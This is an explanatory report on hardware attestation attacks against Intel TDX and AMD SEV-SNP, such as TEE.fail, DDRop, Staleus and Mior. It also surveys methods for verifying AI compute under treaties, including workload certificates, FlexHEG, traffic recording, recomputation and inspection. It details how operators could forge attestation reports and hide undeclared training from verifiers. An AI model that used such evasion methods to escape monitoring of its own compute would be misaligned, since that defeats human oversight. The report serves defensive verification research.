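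## How cheap memory-bus attacks break the CPU enclave

Researchers have produced false CPU reports for both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. Some teams stole a signing key, while others got a genuine processor to sign a false launch measurement. Several attacks used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and observes or alters memory traffic. The interposers work because server enclaves lack protections that Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs had.

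### What server enclaves gave up

Intel's first enclaves, called SGX, protected parts of individual programs on PCs. According to *Poster: TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel changed the encryption when it brought enclaves to servers, to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The PC version's encryption had used a value that changed at every write, so storing the same data twice gave two different ciphertexts. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel has since discontinued the PC version, partly for performance reasons.

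Server memory carries hundreds of gigabytes a second, and the encryption has to keep up. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that manufacturers therefore chose *deterministic* encryption, in which the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. They also left out proof of *freshness*, so the CPU cannot check whether memory holds the latest value written to it.

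A toy cipher shows why each omission matters. The CPU adds the data to its address, multiplies by a secret key of 31, and keeps the remainder on division by 97:

ciphertext = remainder of 31 × (data + address) / 97

Suppose a CVM uses address 12 to store whether a safety filter blocked the latest request, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. Encryption turns a 0 at that address into 81 and a 1 into 15. Over five requests, someone watching the memory sees 81, 81, 15, 81, 15. Without the key, the watcher can still tell that the first, second and fourth requests had the same outcome. If the watcher sent the first request and knows that it passed, they can work out the other four outcomes too.

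Now suppose the CVM keeps a count of unapproved jobs at address 20. The count starts at 0, which the CPU stores as 38. When an unapproved job begins, the software writes 1, which should change the stored value to 69. If an attacker blocks that write, the CPU later reads 38 and correctly decrypts it to 0. Storing a check value beside the data would not help, because the old check value matches the old data. The CPU would need to record how many times it had written to that address, in a place the attacker could not reach.

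### The DDR4 era

The early attacks mostly targeted servers with DDR4, the memory generation before today's DDR5. BadRAM (2024) made a memory module misreport its size, so that two addresses pointed to the same memory location and one of them bypassed SEV-SNP's protection. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) notes that some attacks on memory do not require opening the server, and that AMD has introduced defences against parts of the problem.

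Two interposer attacks followed in the autumn of 2025. Battering RAM used a board costing about $50 to create the same kind of double address while the server was running, which evaded a check at start-up. Keysight reports that it could read and write SGX memory and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. KU Leuven (2025), where some of its developers work, said that anyone with access to the motherboard, such as maintenance staff, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

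WireTap only observed memory traffic, but it recovered the key SGX uses to sign its reports. Anyone who holds that key can pose as genuine SGX hardware, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. The equipment cost under $1,000 and the attack took less than 45 minutes.

Intel could still point out that both 2025 attacks were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4. That defence lasted about a month.

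### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues published an attack on DDR5 servers, including those using Intel TDX. Earlier work had put the cost of observing server memory at around $170,000. They did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, and they consider this within a hobbyist's reach. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its host software, both of which an operator has.

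Their main target was Intel's *provisioning certification key*. Each Intel server has one, and it vouches for the key that signs SGX and TDX reports. The software that uses it keeps it in encrypted memory. Deterministic encryption leaked enough about a single signature for the team to work out the key. This is possible because each signature uses a one-time secret number, k. In simplified form, the signature contains

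s = (h + r × d) / k

where h is the hash of the message, r is a public number and d is the private key. If d is 20, k is 5, h is 10 and r is 3, then s is 70/5, or 14. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the formula:

d = (s × k − h) / r = (14 × 5 − 10) / 3 = 20

Real signatures do the same calculation with remainders of very large numbers. The memory patterns revealed k, and the signature supplied the rest.

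The key came from a machine that Intel's checks rated "UpToDate", the best available status. With the key, the team could approve its own signing keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on a computer with no enclave running. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes and that a TDX report with nonsensical measurements passed verification at the highest trust level.

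The attack could not reach AMD's attestation key because that key stays in a separate security processor and never enters main memory. But the team extracted an ordinary signing key from a program inside an SEV-SNP machine, even though the AMD processor had *ciphertext hiding* turned on. This feature stops host software from reading encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone from reading the memory bus. The relay attacks on attested TLS require a stolen signing key like this one.

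The team also tested how a stolen Intel key affects GPU evidence, using two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running without enclave protection, and the GPU report could come from a different computer. This is Parno's cuckoo attack, which pairing was supposed to prevent.

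### DDRop

TEE.fail could read memory traffic but not change it, and it had to slow the memory down to keep up, which a careful verifier might notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) removed both limits. Its interposer runs at full DDR5 speed and drops chosen writes, so the CPU keeps reading old data as if it were current. The parts cost $159, excluding assembly and development. The attacker has to visit the machine once to install the interposer and can do everything else through software.

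A team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed the DDRop attack in September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first interposer attack to alter what an up-to-date TDX system does. It also interferes with SEV-SNP, but the results on TDX are the most serious.

TDX encrypts the tables that control memory access and keeps them in main memory. By making the CPU use outdated entries, the team gave its own CVM access to any address in the machine. In one experiment, it switched a victim's CVM into debug mode, which let the host copy that CVM's memory in plaintext. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. The team then restored the original data, and the victim's CVM kept running with its attestation status unchanged.

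The other experiment matters more to an inspector. The team started a CVM with software of its own choosing and overwrote its launch measurement with that of an approved image. When this CVM requested a report, the CPU signed the false value. TDX stores the launch measurement in main memory, where DDRop could reach it, rather than in a separate chip, as a TPM does. The report was false even though the signing key stayed secret, because the team had changed the measurement before the CPU signed it.

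TDX has an optional stronger mode called cryptographic integrity. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it would block the debug-mode attack by preventing tampering with memory encrypted under another CVM's key. It would not stop someone from changing their own CVM's launch measurement, which is all a cheating operator or tenant needs to do. The team did not report altering TDX's runtime registers, which can log the containers a CVM loads. If the CPU stores these registers in the same place as the launch measurement, the log would be just as easy to rewrite.

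### Breaking SEV-SNP without touching the hardware

On AMD processors, a separate core called the Platform Security Processor (PSP) measures each CVM and signs its reports. It also sets up a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. Overlapping teams at ETH Zurich found several ways for the host's software to interfere with these tasks.

Fabricked misrouted the PSP's memory traffic as the protection started. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that this gave a malicious host full access to CVM memory and let it forge attestation reports. Staleus had much the same effect as DDRop but didn't need an interposer. XCA's *Staleus* (2026), the attack's project page, explains that a hypervisor could make the PSP work from outdated memory and so falsify the stored attestation data. The attack succeeded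 every time on both EPYC processors tested, one Zen 4 and one Zen 5, which are AMD's two latest server generations.

Mior, an attack made public in November 2026, leaves part of the ownership table unprotected while every start-up check passes. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers read and changed a CVM's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied a harmless image's launch measurement into a malicious CVM, which then obtained signed reports describing the harmless image. Ciphertext hiding did not stop the attack. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, and an add-on device such as a graphics card. The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

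SEV-SNP is meant to resist these attacks, since AMD's design treats the hypervisor and the start-up firmware as hostile. AMD has accepted Staleus as a valid vulnerability. For Mior, it lists new SEV firmware dated 12 August and planned to give server makers a further update in December. Once a fix is available, a verifier can require the fixed version. But Staleus was reported to AMD in September 2025 and presented at a conference in August 2026, and anyone else who found the flaw before the fix could have forged reports from a machine that looked fully up to date.

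Shen and Qin went after AMD's signing key itself. AMD ties each key to a firmware version so that a break-in on old firmware cannot produce reports for new firmware. It does this with a chain of hashes that starts from a root secret in the chip's fuses:

secret for version (v − 1) = H(secret for version v)

An attacker who breaks into firmware version 5 can compute the secrets for versions 4 and below, but would have to reverse the hash to get the secret for version 6. Anyone with the root secret can compute the secret for every version. Shen and Qin extracted the root secret through software alone on EPYC Milan, the first processors with SEV-SNP. With it, they could forge reports for any firmware version, including those AMD has not yet released.

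AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But that flaw is in read-only code inside the processor, so no update can fix it. A verifier cannot tell whether a perfect report from a Milan processor is forged, and would be wise to refuse all processors of that generation. Shen and Qin suggest that AMD could derive its keys from hashes of the firmware, as the H100 does, but a leaked root secret would defeat that method too.

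Other work broke parts of SEV-SNP's protection. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) leaked passwords and encryption keys by having the processor re-encrypt a CVM's data at addresses they chose. *StackWarp* (2026) describes how a host could redirect a CVM's execution. Skyfall, published alongside Mior, recovered a disk-encryption key, although the team had altered the test machine to pause at a convenient moment.

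| Attack | Target | Access needed | Equipment | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | SEV-SNP | Memory module, and host software | No interposer | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | SGX with DDR4 | Physical, and host software | Under $1,000 | Stolen signing key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical, and host software | About $50 | False attestation on SEV-SNP |
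| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical, and host software | Under $1,000 | Stolen Intel certification key |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | SEV-SNP | Host software | None | False attestation |
| Shen and Qin (May 2026) | SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Host software and firmware | None | Stolen root secret |
| Staleus (August 2026) | SEV-SNP on Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Host software | None | Full access to a CVM's memory |
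| DDRop (September 2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | One visit, and host software | $159 | False launch measurement on TDX |
| Mior (November 2026) | SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Host software and firmware | An add-on device | False launch measurement |

Staleus does not apply to TDX, which has no equivalent of the PSP. A tenant worried about remote attacks by hackers or a rogue administrator might therefore prefer Intel. The choice matters less to an inspector, since the operator has physical access to its own servers.

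### What happens to the GPU's evidence

None of these attacks compromised the GPU's attestation key. An interposer fits between a plug-in memory module and its socket, and an H100 has no such socket because its memory is beside the processor. The GPU's report remains genuine, but the verifier has only the CPU's attestation as evidence of which software controls the GPU.

Take the company that declared an approved chatbot and switched to fine-tuning a forbidden model. An inspector now requires a paired report, and the chatbot's image permits nothing else. The company could get round this in more than one way:

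| | Stolen Intel key | False launch measurement | Secrets read from the approved CVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU's report | Genuine, perhaps from another computer | Genuine | Genuine |
| CPU's signature | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Launch measurement | Matches the chatbot's image | Matches the chatbot's image | Matches the chatbot's image |
| What controls the GPU | Any software, with no CVM | A CVM running any software | The approved image, whose secrets the company knows |

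With a stolen key, the company needs no CVM. It writes the approved measurement into a report, fills the report-data field with a hash of a genuine GPU report, and signs the result with the key. The GPU running the workload can stay in its ordinary, unprotected mode as long as another GPU supplies the genuine report.

A false launch measurement is harder to catch because everything else the inspector sees is true. The measurement misidentifies the running software, but a real CVM on a real Intel or AMD processor controls the same GPU that signed the report, and that GPU is in confidential mode with approved firmware. Recording the identifiers of every CPU and GPU in advance would not reveal the cheat, since the reports come from the right hardware.

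The last column describes a possible attack that no team has reported testing with a GPU. The driver keeps the GPU session keys in the CVM's memory. An attacker who could read them might decrypt the traffic to the GPU and, if they also controlled the host, replace commands in transit.

In all three cases, the GPU's hardware works as NVIDIA designed it, and NVIDIA could not fix the problem by changing the GPU's firmware. According to SecurityWeek, the TEE.fail researchers warn that keys taken from the CPU can also compromise NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing. A buyer who compares only GPUs would miss this risk.

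### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail on the day of its release. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the work extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and to Xeon 6, and states that its enclaves are still not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says that AMD will not release mitigations. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could fix the memory encryption, so the existing processors will remain vulnerable.

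Both companies had documented before the attacks that their protections don't cover physical tampering by the operator. That limit is reasonable for a customer who trusts the security of a cloud provider's building but worries about its software. But the industry presents confidential computing as protection even from the provider. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain networks that let anybody join with a server in any location and relied on attestation to keep participants honest. A treaty that accepted attestation reports from a suspected state's own data centre would make the same mistake, because the state could tamper with the hardware.

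### Guarded data centres

The next defence is the data centre's physical security. The Ritual essay describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres, and argues that an interposer attack there would be hard to hide. Someone has to bring in the equipment, fit it to a live server and get away, and everyone involved might talk. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, arguing that one whistleblower could ruin a cloud business that spied on its customers.

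This protects well against strangers, but De Meulemeester and colleagues list others who could get in, including technicians with access to the racks, suppliers who tamper with parts in transit, and governments that compel a provider to cooperate.

If the operator is the party under inspection, the guards work for the suspect. They would keep the inspector out while the operator's own staff fitted the boards. Nor would a state that runs a secret training programme fear losing customers. The expense is trivial too. To hide 1% of a site with 10,000 GPUs, an operator would have to falsify the reports of 100 GPUs, or 13 eight-GPU servers. With one DDRop board in each, the parts would cost

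13 × $159 = $2,067

The risk of a whistleblower does remain, and it may deter some operators more than the hardware does.

Several schemes let a verifier confirm where a processor is or who owns it. AMD can give each cloud provider separate signing keys, so that a report shows which provider it came from. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign a list of its processors' identifiers. Like TEE Anchor, these schemes can reveal that a server supposedly in a guarded building is really in a basement, but they don't help when the verifier suspects the owner.

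The Proof of Cloud Alliance is closer to what an inspector needs, because its members, several independent organisations, keep a shared register of processors and their locations and may visit a machine in person before adding it. A visit can confirm where a server was that day, but someone could open it the following week, and detecting that would take seals or further inspections.

### Revoking stolen keys

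A manufacturer that learns of a stolen key can revoke its certificate, and verifiers will then reject anything signed with that key. Each of Intel's keys is tied to one machine, so revoking one would not affect other customers. An owner can also reset an Intel server's attestation identity, which gives the server a new identifier and invalidates endorsements of the old one. *TEE Anchor* points out that an organisation can withdraw its own endorsement faster than a manufacturer can revoke a key, because it doesn't have to wait for anyone else.

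All of this depends on somebody reporting the theft. A tenant's cloud provider would want to report it, but an operator that stole the key from its own server would not. Observing memory traffic also leaves the server working normally and its status "UpToDate". If the stolen key were revoked, the operator could replace it by attacking the same server again, which would take another 15 minutes.

Revocation also comes too late to protect evidence already collected. Suppose an inspector collects a report every day for a year and then learns that the operator had the signing key. Unless the inspector can establish when the key was stolen, none of the 365 reports is reliable evidence, because the operator could have signed them all itself.

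DDRop and Mior produced false launch measurements without exposing the signing keys, and the reports came from the machines named in them, so a verifier has no leaked key to revoke. For Mior, the verifier can require fixed firmware. For DDRop, it could only reject every processor of the affected types, which would exclude most of the servers that run GPU confidential computing.

### Memory that can prove it is current

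The lasting remedy is to restore the protections that server enclaves gave up, commonly by storing a counter and a check value with each block of memory. The counter goes up at every write and feeds into the encryption, so writing the same data again no longer produces the same ciphertext. The check value covers both the data and the counter, so neither can change alone.

An attacker could still put back an old block along with its old counter and check value. To prevent this, the CPU groups the counters and protects each group with another counter, and so on until a single counter remains. It keeps that counter inside the chip, where the attacker cannot reach it, so an old block would no longer match it.

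The cost grows with the size of the memory. Suppose each 64-byte block needs an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte check value, and each higher counter covers eight below it:

| Protected memory | Blocks | Extra storage for the blocks | Levels of counters above them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 MB | 2²³ (8.4 million) | 128 MB | 8 |
| 1 TB | 2³⁴ (17 billion) | 256 GB | 12 |

In the worst case, reading one block from the larger memory would mean checking 12 more counters. Real designs avoid most of these checks by keeping recently used counters inside the chip, but programs that jump around in memory would still slow down. Chuang and colleagues call for more research on how to provide these guarantees for large memories. The slowdown may matter less for AI servers than for most others because their heaviest arithmetic uses the GPU's memory, but moving data between the CPU and the GPU would probably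 become slower.

A compromise with less overhead would be to fully protect only a small region of memory that holds the attestation keys, the launch measurements and the tables that control access to memory. Intel's PC enclaves show that this is practical for a few hundred megabytes. It should stop the forgeries that TEE.fail and DDRop achieved on TDX, but the tenant's own data would remain exposed. In one test, Chuang and colleagues ignored the attestation keys and took a blockchain network's key directly from the memory of the program that used it. An attacker could take a CVM's TLS key or GPU session keys in the same way.

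Either design needs new processors, and operators will keep their current ones for years. Better memory also would not have stopped Mior or Shen and Qin's attack, because those exploited the way AMD's processors start up and guard their fuses. An inspector who waits for the next generation of hardware would still be relying on its manufacturer to have secured both the startup process and the fuses.

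## Gathering evidence of the computation itself

A boot record is most informative about later computation when it identifies firmware that logs or restricts every workload. The H100's firmware does neither, but future firmware could. Without such firmware, a verifier has to gather evidence from outside the chip by adding separate hardware, recording traffic, repeating some of the calculations or visiting the site.

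### Firmware that logs every workload

Baker and colleagues propose *workload certificates*, which are signed statements of how a chip produced its results. A certificate might state that particular code and data produced a trained model, or that a particular model wrote a piece of text. Their design has four steps:

1. Secure boot ensures that the chips run only system software that follows the logging rules.
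2. When the operator loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or serving, and where in memory the weights and data will be.
3. The system software checks this declaration against the code and the data moving through the chips.
4. It checks the job against the agreed rules, for example by running a safety test on the model, and signs a certificate. It can also sign a log for the verifier to check later.

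Under this scheme, the company that switched from serving its approved chatbot to fine-tuning a forbidden model would have to declare a training job. If it declared the job as serving instead, step 3 should reveal that the job was changing the weights.

Step 3 is also the hardest to build. An operator could disguise the new weights as ordinary output, and Baker and colleagues list detecting disguised models and data as an open problem.

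The logging software also has to keep running. An update could remove the option to turn off secure boot, although hardware makers have tried this before and left exploitable flaws. A hardware counter could advance whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware. The verifier could also send attestation requests at random times and require quick answers. Physical attacks remain possible. Petrie and Aarne describe a common one, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage as it checks the signature, so that the check wrongly passes.

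An operator might simply delete an incriminating certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to catch this:

- The chip keeps a protected count of the certificates it has issued. If the count is 500 and the verifier has received 499, one is missing.
- The chip keeps the certificates in memory and never loses power. It can prove this by returning a password that the verifier supplied at start-up.
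- Each certificate lists the GPU-hours used. If a GPU ran for 720 hours and its certificates cover 650, the operator has 70 hours to explain.
- The chip slows down unless the verifier regularly confirms that it has received the certificates.

The count and the stored certificates help only if the software logs every job. A malicious CPU could send a chip unlogged instructions, or the operator could add chips to the cluster that lack the logging software. To prevent this, compliant chips could refuse to work with any chip that lacks a certificate from the verifier. Like attestation, the scheme also fails if the operator steals the signing key.

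### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and Aarne propose moving the checks to dedicated hardware. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or *FlexHEG*, has a *guarantee processor* that monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, and a *secure enclosure* that protects both the processor and the accelerator from tampering. The guarantee processor can be much simpler than an accelerator, and its design can be public. It could certify that a job followed the rules without revealing the model.

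The guarantee processor would ideally sit on the path that all data and instructions take into the accelerator. The most practical place is the network card, because data centres can already install cards from different makers. The card handles traffic between servers and can read GPU memory directly. The developer would declare each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the guarantee processor would recompute random parts of the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power, enough to recheck roughly 0.5% of the work.

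The same hardware could count the operations behind a trained model. In the FlexHEG design, each message between GPUs lists how many operations each GPU contributed, so that none are counted twice. Suppose GPU A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to GPU B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The list (A: 2,000, B: 1,000) gives the correct total of 3,000. If each GPU kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. For a cluster of a million accelerators, the list would take up only about 30 MB.

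An operator could try to evade a limit by splitting a large training run into smaller ones and bringing the partly trained model back in as outside data. The guarantee processor could require an auditor to vouch for outside data or delay its use. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

The enclosure can be *tamper-evident*, so that inspectors can see if someone has opened it, or *tamper-responsive*, so that opening it erases the keys or destroys the chip. A wire mesh in the walls can detect drilling or cutting. Cooling complicates the design, because an accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to pass through the walls. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to build than one around each chip, but a single breach then exposes many GPUs, and technicians need to open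 it more often for repairs. Petrie and Aarne think that nation-states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against state-level attackers as an open challenge.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment of FlexHEG by 2027. They estimated that the main research projects would take roughly 50 to 90 person-years in total, and thought deployment could follow within two to four years if integration went smoothly. Building the design into new accelerators and waiting for them to replace older ones would take about four to eight years. A year later, Ansari still rated FlexHEG as needing research and development.

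NVIDIA's confidential mode also conflicts with the network-card design, because it stops other companies' devices from reading GPU memory. Unless NVIDIA changed this, a verifier would have to choose between protecting the GPU by pairing it with a CPU enclave and having a separate processor read the GPU's memory.

### Recording network traffic

A verifier can also record what enters and leaves a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway on every cable to the outside world:

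1. The gateway hashes the contents of each message and sends only the hash to the verifier.
2. The operator stores the messages.
3. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator supplies the matching messages to a secure facility.
4. The facility repeats the declared computation and checks that it gives the recorded output.

The verifier never reads the messages, and the operator can't alter them afterwards without changing their hashes. The hashes travel along an optical fibre with a passive splitter, which gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. So neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls.

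An operator could try to hide information in the timing of messages or in their routing fields, so the gateway evens out the timing and rewrites those fields. It does not remove information hidden in users' prompts, which can contain anything. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

The gateway can record traffic without information about the workload, but step 4 requires the code, the model and the inputs. The gateway also doesn't prevent secret work inside the data centre. An operator could train a forbidden model there for months, and the gateway would only make it harder to send the results out. Somebody would still have to guard the building against hidden radios and smuggled disks.

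Recording devices inside the data centre could capture the GPU kernels and intermediate results. Baker and colleagues point out that the volume is enormous. A link carrying 100 GB a second would fill a 1 TB disk in ten seconds, so the devices could keep only a sample. Nobody has yet worked out how to show that the captured traffic came only from the declared program. Confidential computing makes this harder by encrypting the traffic. The operator could disclose keys under controlled conditions, or leave confidential computing off in normal operation and turn it on for occasional tests.

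Instead of analysing traffic, a verifier could restrict it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow ones to everything else. Text needs little bandwidth. If a group produces 100,000 tokens a second and each takes up 200 bytes, it needs 20 MB a second. Training across groups requires them to exchange changes to the weights. For a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, one full exchange is 140 GB, which would take

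140,000 MB / 20 MB per second = 7,000 seconds

or almost two hours, and ordinary training makes such exchanges constantly. This method needs no access to code, but newer training methods communicate much less. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

### Recomputing a random sample

Repeating a calculation tests the declared result directly. The operator logs its work in short segments and gives the verifier a hash of each. The verifier then picks segments at random and reruns them on trusted computers. A segment could be one chatbot prompt and its answer, or the training steps between two saved copies of a model.

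If a fraction p of the logged segments is false and the verifier reruns k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 1% of segments false and 300 reruns, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The same 300 reruns are enough whether the log contains a hundred thousand segments or a hundred million. Rarer cheating takes more reruns to find:

| Segments rerun | 1% false | 0.1% false |
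|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95.0% |

The operator has to hand over the hashes before learning which segments the verifier will choose. The table also assumes that rerunning a false segment always exposes it. If a rerun exposed it only half the time, 300 reruns would have a 78% chance of catching an operator who falsified 1% of the segments.

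Some false segments would pass a rerun. Baker and colleagues describe code that appears to train a model but overwrites its weights with values hidden in the training data. Rerunning this code would give the same weights. An operator could also join parts of two genuine training runs, so that only the segment at the join is false. If the log has 10,000 segments, rerunning 300 at random has a 3% chance of including that one. The verifier would need to check every segment with a test that takes little compute, such as looking for abrupt changes in the weights. Requiring the operator to train on data in a random order would block forgeries that depend on a chosen order. It is unclear whether measures like these can rule out every forgery.

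Recomputation requires more knowledge of the workload than any other method, because the verifier's computers need the code, weights and data. The verifier could supply and guard these computers while the operator controls what information leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

### When honest reruns disagree

An honest rerun can give a slightly different answer because computers round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

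On a GPU, the order of operations depends on the chip, the software and often the *batch size*, the number of requests processed together. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that a correct computation may therefore fail to match bit for bit when rerun. A verifier can accept small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that errors stayed small when both training and serving were rerun, but grew with the length of the segment. Shorter segments reduce the errors but require the operator to compute hashes more often. A tolerance also gives a cheating operator some room to hide messages in the outputs or run slightly different software.

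Operators can instead make the GPU add numbers in the same order every time. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now do this. An early version reduced output by about 20%, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own version. *DiFR* (2025) notes that an exact comparison works when the model, software and hardware are fixed, but predicts that verifiers will need statistical tests when these vary.

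*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that the operator can often just record the conditions of a run. Repeated runs matched exactly when they used the same GPU model, software, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size. The exceptions were certain kernels for compressed models, in which the order of additions varies unpredictably. Of these conditions, only the batch size usually changes while a model is serving, and recording it adds one number to the log for each pass through the model. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary CPU, so the verifier may not need identical hardware.

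The rounding errors can then serve as a fingerprint of the operator's hardware and software. If an operator secretly added a request to a batch, the errors in the declared requests might change. Checking for such changes would not catch every hidden request, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results. Batch size had no effect on the results when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. These experiments covered serving, so they do not show that large training runs are equally reproducible.

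### Accounting for undeclared work

Every rerun could succeed while the operator trained a forbidden model and left it out of the log. To detect missing work, the verifier has to compare the log with the total amount of computing that the site could have done. Baker and colleagues give one way to do this *compute accounting*:

GPU-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

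Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. Suppose a site has 10,000 GPUs, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. In 30 days they provide 7.2 million GPU-hours. The operator declares 10²⁵ operations, and the reruns support its log:

| Assumed utilisation | GPU-hours accounted for | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.94 million | 3.5% |
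| 45% | 6.17 million | 14.3% |

A small change in the assumed utilisation changes the unexplained share by more than ten percentage points. With that much uncertainty, the 1% of hidden capacity in Gloria Z's treaty example would be too small to detect. Verifiers can improve the utilisation estimate by testing the declared workload on similar machines. Even so, this accounting is much better at ruling out large diversions than small ones.

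Other measurements could narrow the gap. H100s count their operations, but Ansari considers these counters weak evidence when the operator is hostile, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Power meter readings are harder to falsify. Classifiers using power, network and processor data have identified training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but Ansari found no systematic tests against operators who disguise their work. Researchers have begun to study such cases, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a dataset of electrical measurements from H200 GPUs in which training is hidden within declared serving.

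An operator could also hide undeclared work by overstating its declared work, either by reporting the same job twice or by submitting code with useless calculations that it never ran. Gloria Z suggests a test that doesn't rely on the log. The verifier asks a GPU for a quick calculation using the declared model's weights, and a GPU holding a different model in memory would answer too late.

### Inspectors on site

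Physical inspection needs no new technology, and Ansari rates it as deployable now. Inspectors can count chips, trace cables, install meters and cameras, and seal servers without knowing anything about the workload. They can also look for the memory-bus attack boards that make a CPU sign false reports. In the previous section's example, an operator fitted boards to 13 of a site's 1,250 servers. If inspectors opened 250 of those servers at random without warning, and could recognise a board on sight, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

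Opening a fifth of a site's servers would be slow and disruptive, and seals could reduce how often inspectors need to do it. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, although it would be hard to defeat seals across much of a data centre without being noticed.

Scher and Thiergart argue that greater physical access can often make up for immature technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, takes this approach, with continuous on-site checks of total chip use and reruns of declared workloads. Where these cannot give enough assurance, operators must switch the chips off and keep them off, with verification by inspectors or other approved methods. Switching a chip off removes the need to find out what it computed, but the operator loses the use of it. Inspectors also can't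 tell what a running chip is computing by looking at it, and can visit only the sites they know about.

Each method supports different premises, and some are much closer to use than others:

| Method | Premises it supports | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Workload certificates | Persistence and constraint, if the logging software cannot be bypassed | Limited versions exist, but detecting disguised workloads is unsolved |
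| Guarantee processor | Constraint, and binding if the enclosure holds | Needs research and development |
| Traffic recording | Coverage of data entering and leaving the site | Design for a demonstration device |
| Recomputation | Tests the claimed result directly, so it relies less on persistence and constraint | Practical for some serving, but less mature for training |
| Compute accounting | Coverage of the site's total computing time | Coarse metering is available, but not proven against disguise |
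| Physical inspection | Key secrecy and binding, by deterring tampering and relays | Deployable now |

### Evidence from inside or outside the chip

Researchers disagree about where the main evidence should come from. Those who favor on-chip evidence argue that the chip handles the actual code and data. Baker and colleagues explain that outside devices have to infer what a chip is doing from traffic, power or other signals, which leaves room for error and disguise. They think on-chip methods could eventually leave the smallest margins of error. Such methods could also use security features that accelerators already have.

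The case for separate hardware is that AI chips are hard to secure. Their makers compete on speed and release dates, and adding security can make a chip slower and delay its release. Chips are also hard to fix after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A verifier could replace a faulty guarantee processor or network recorder without discarding the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour a dedicated processor, although they would also accept one built into the accelerator if outsiders could audit it.

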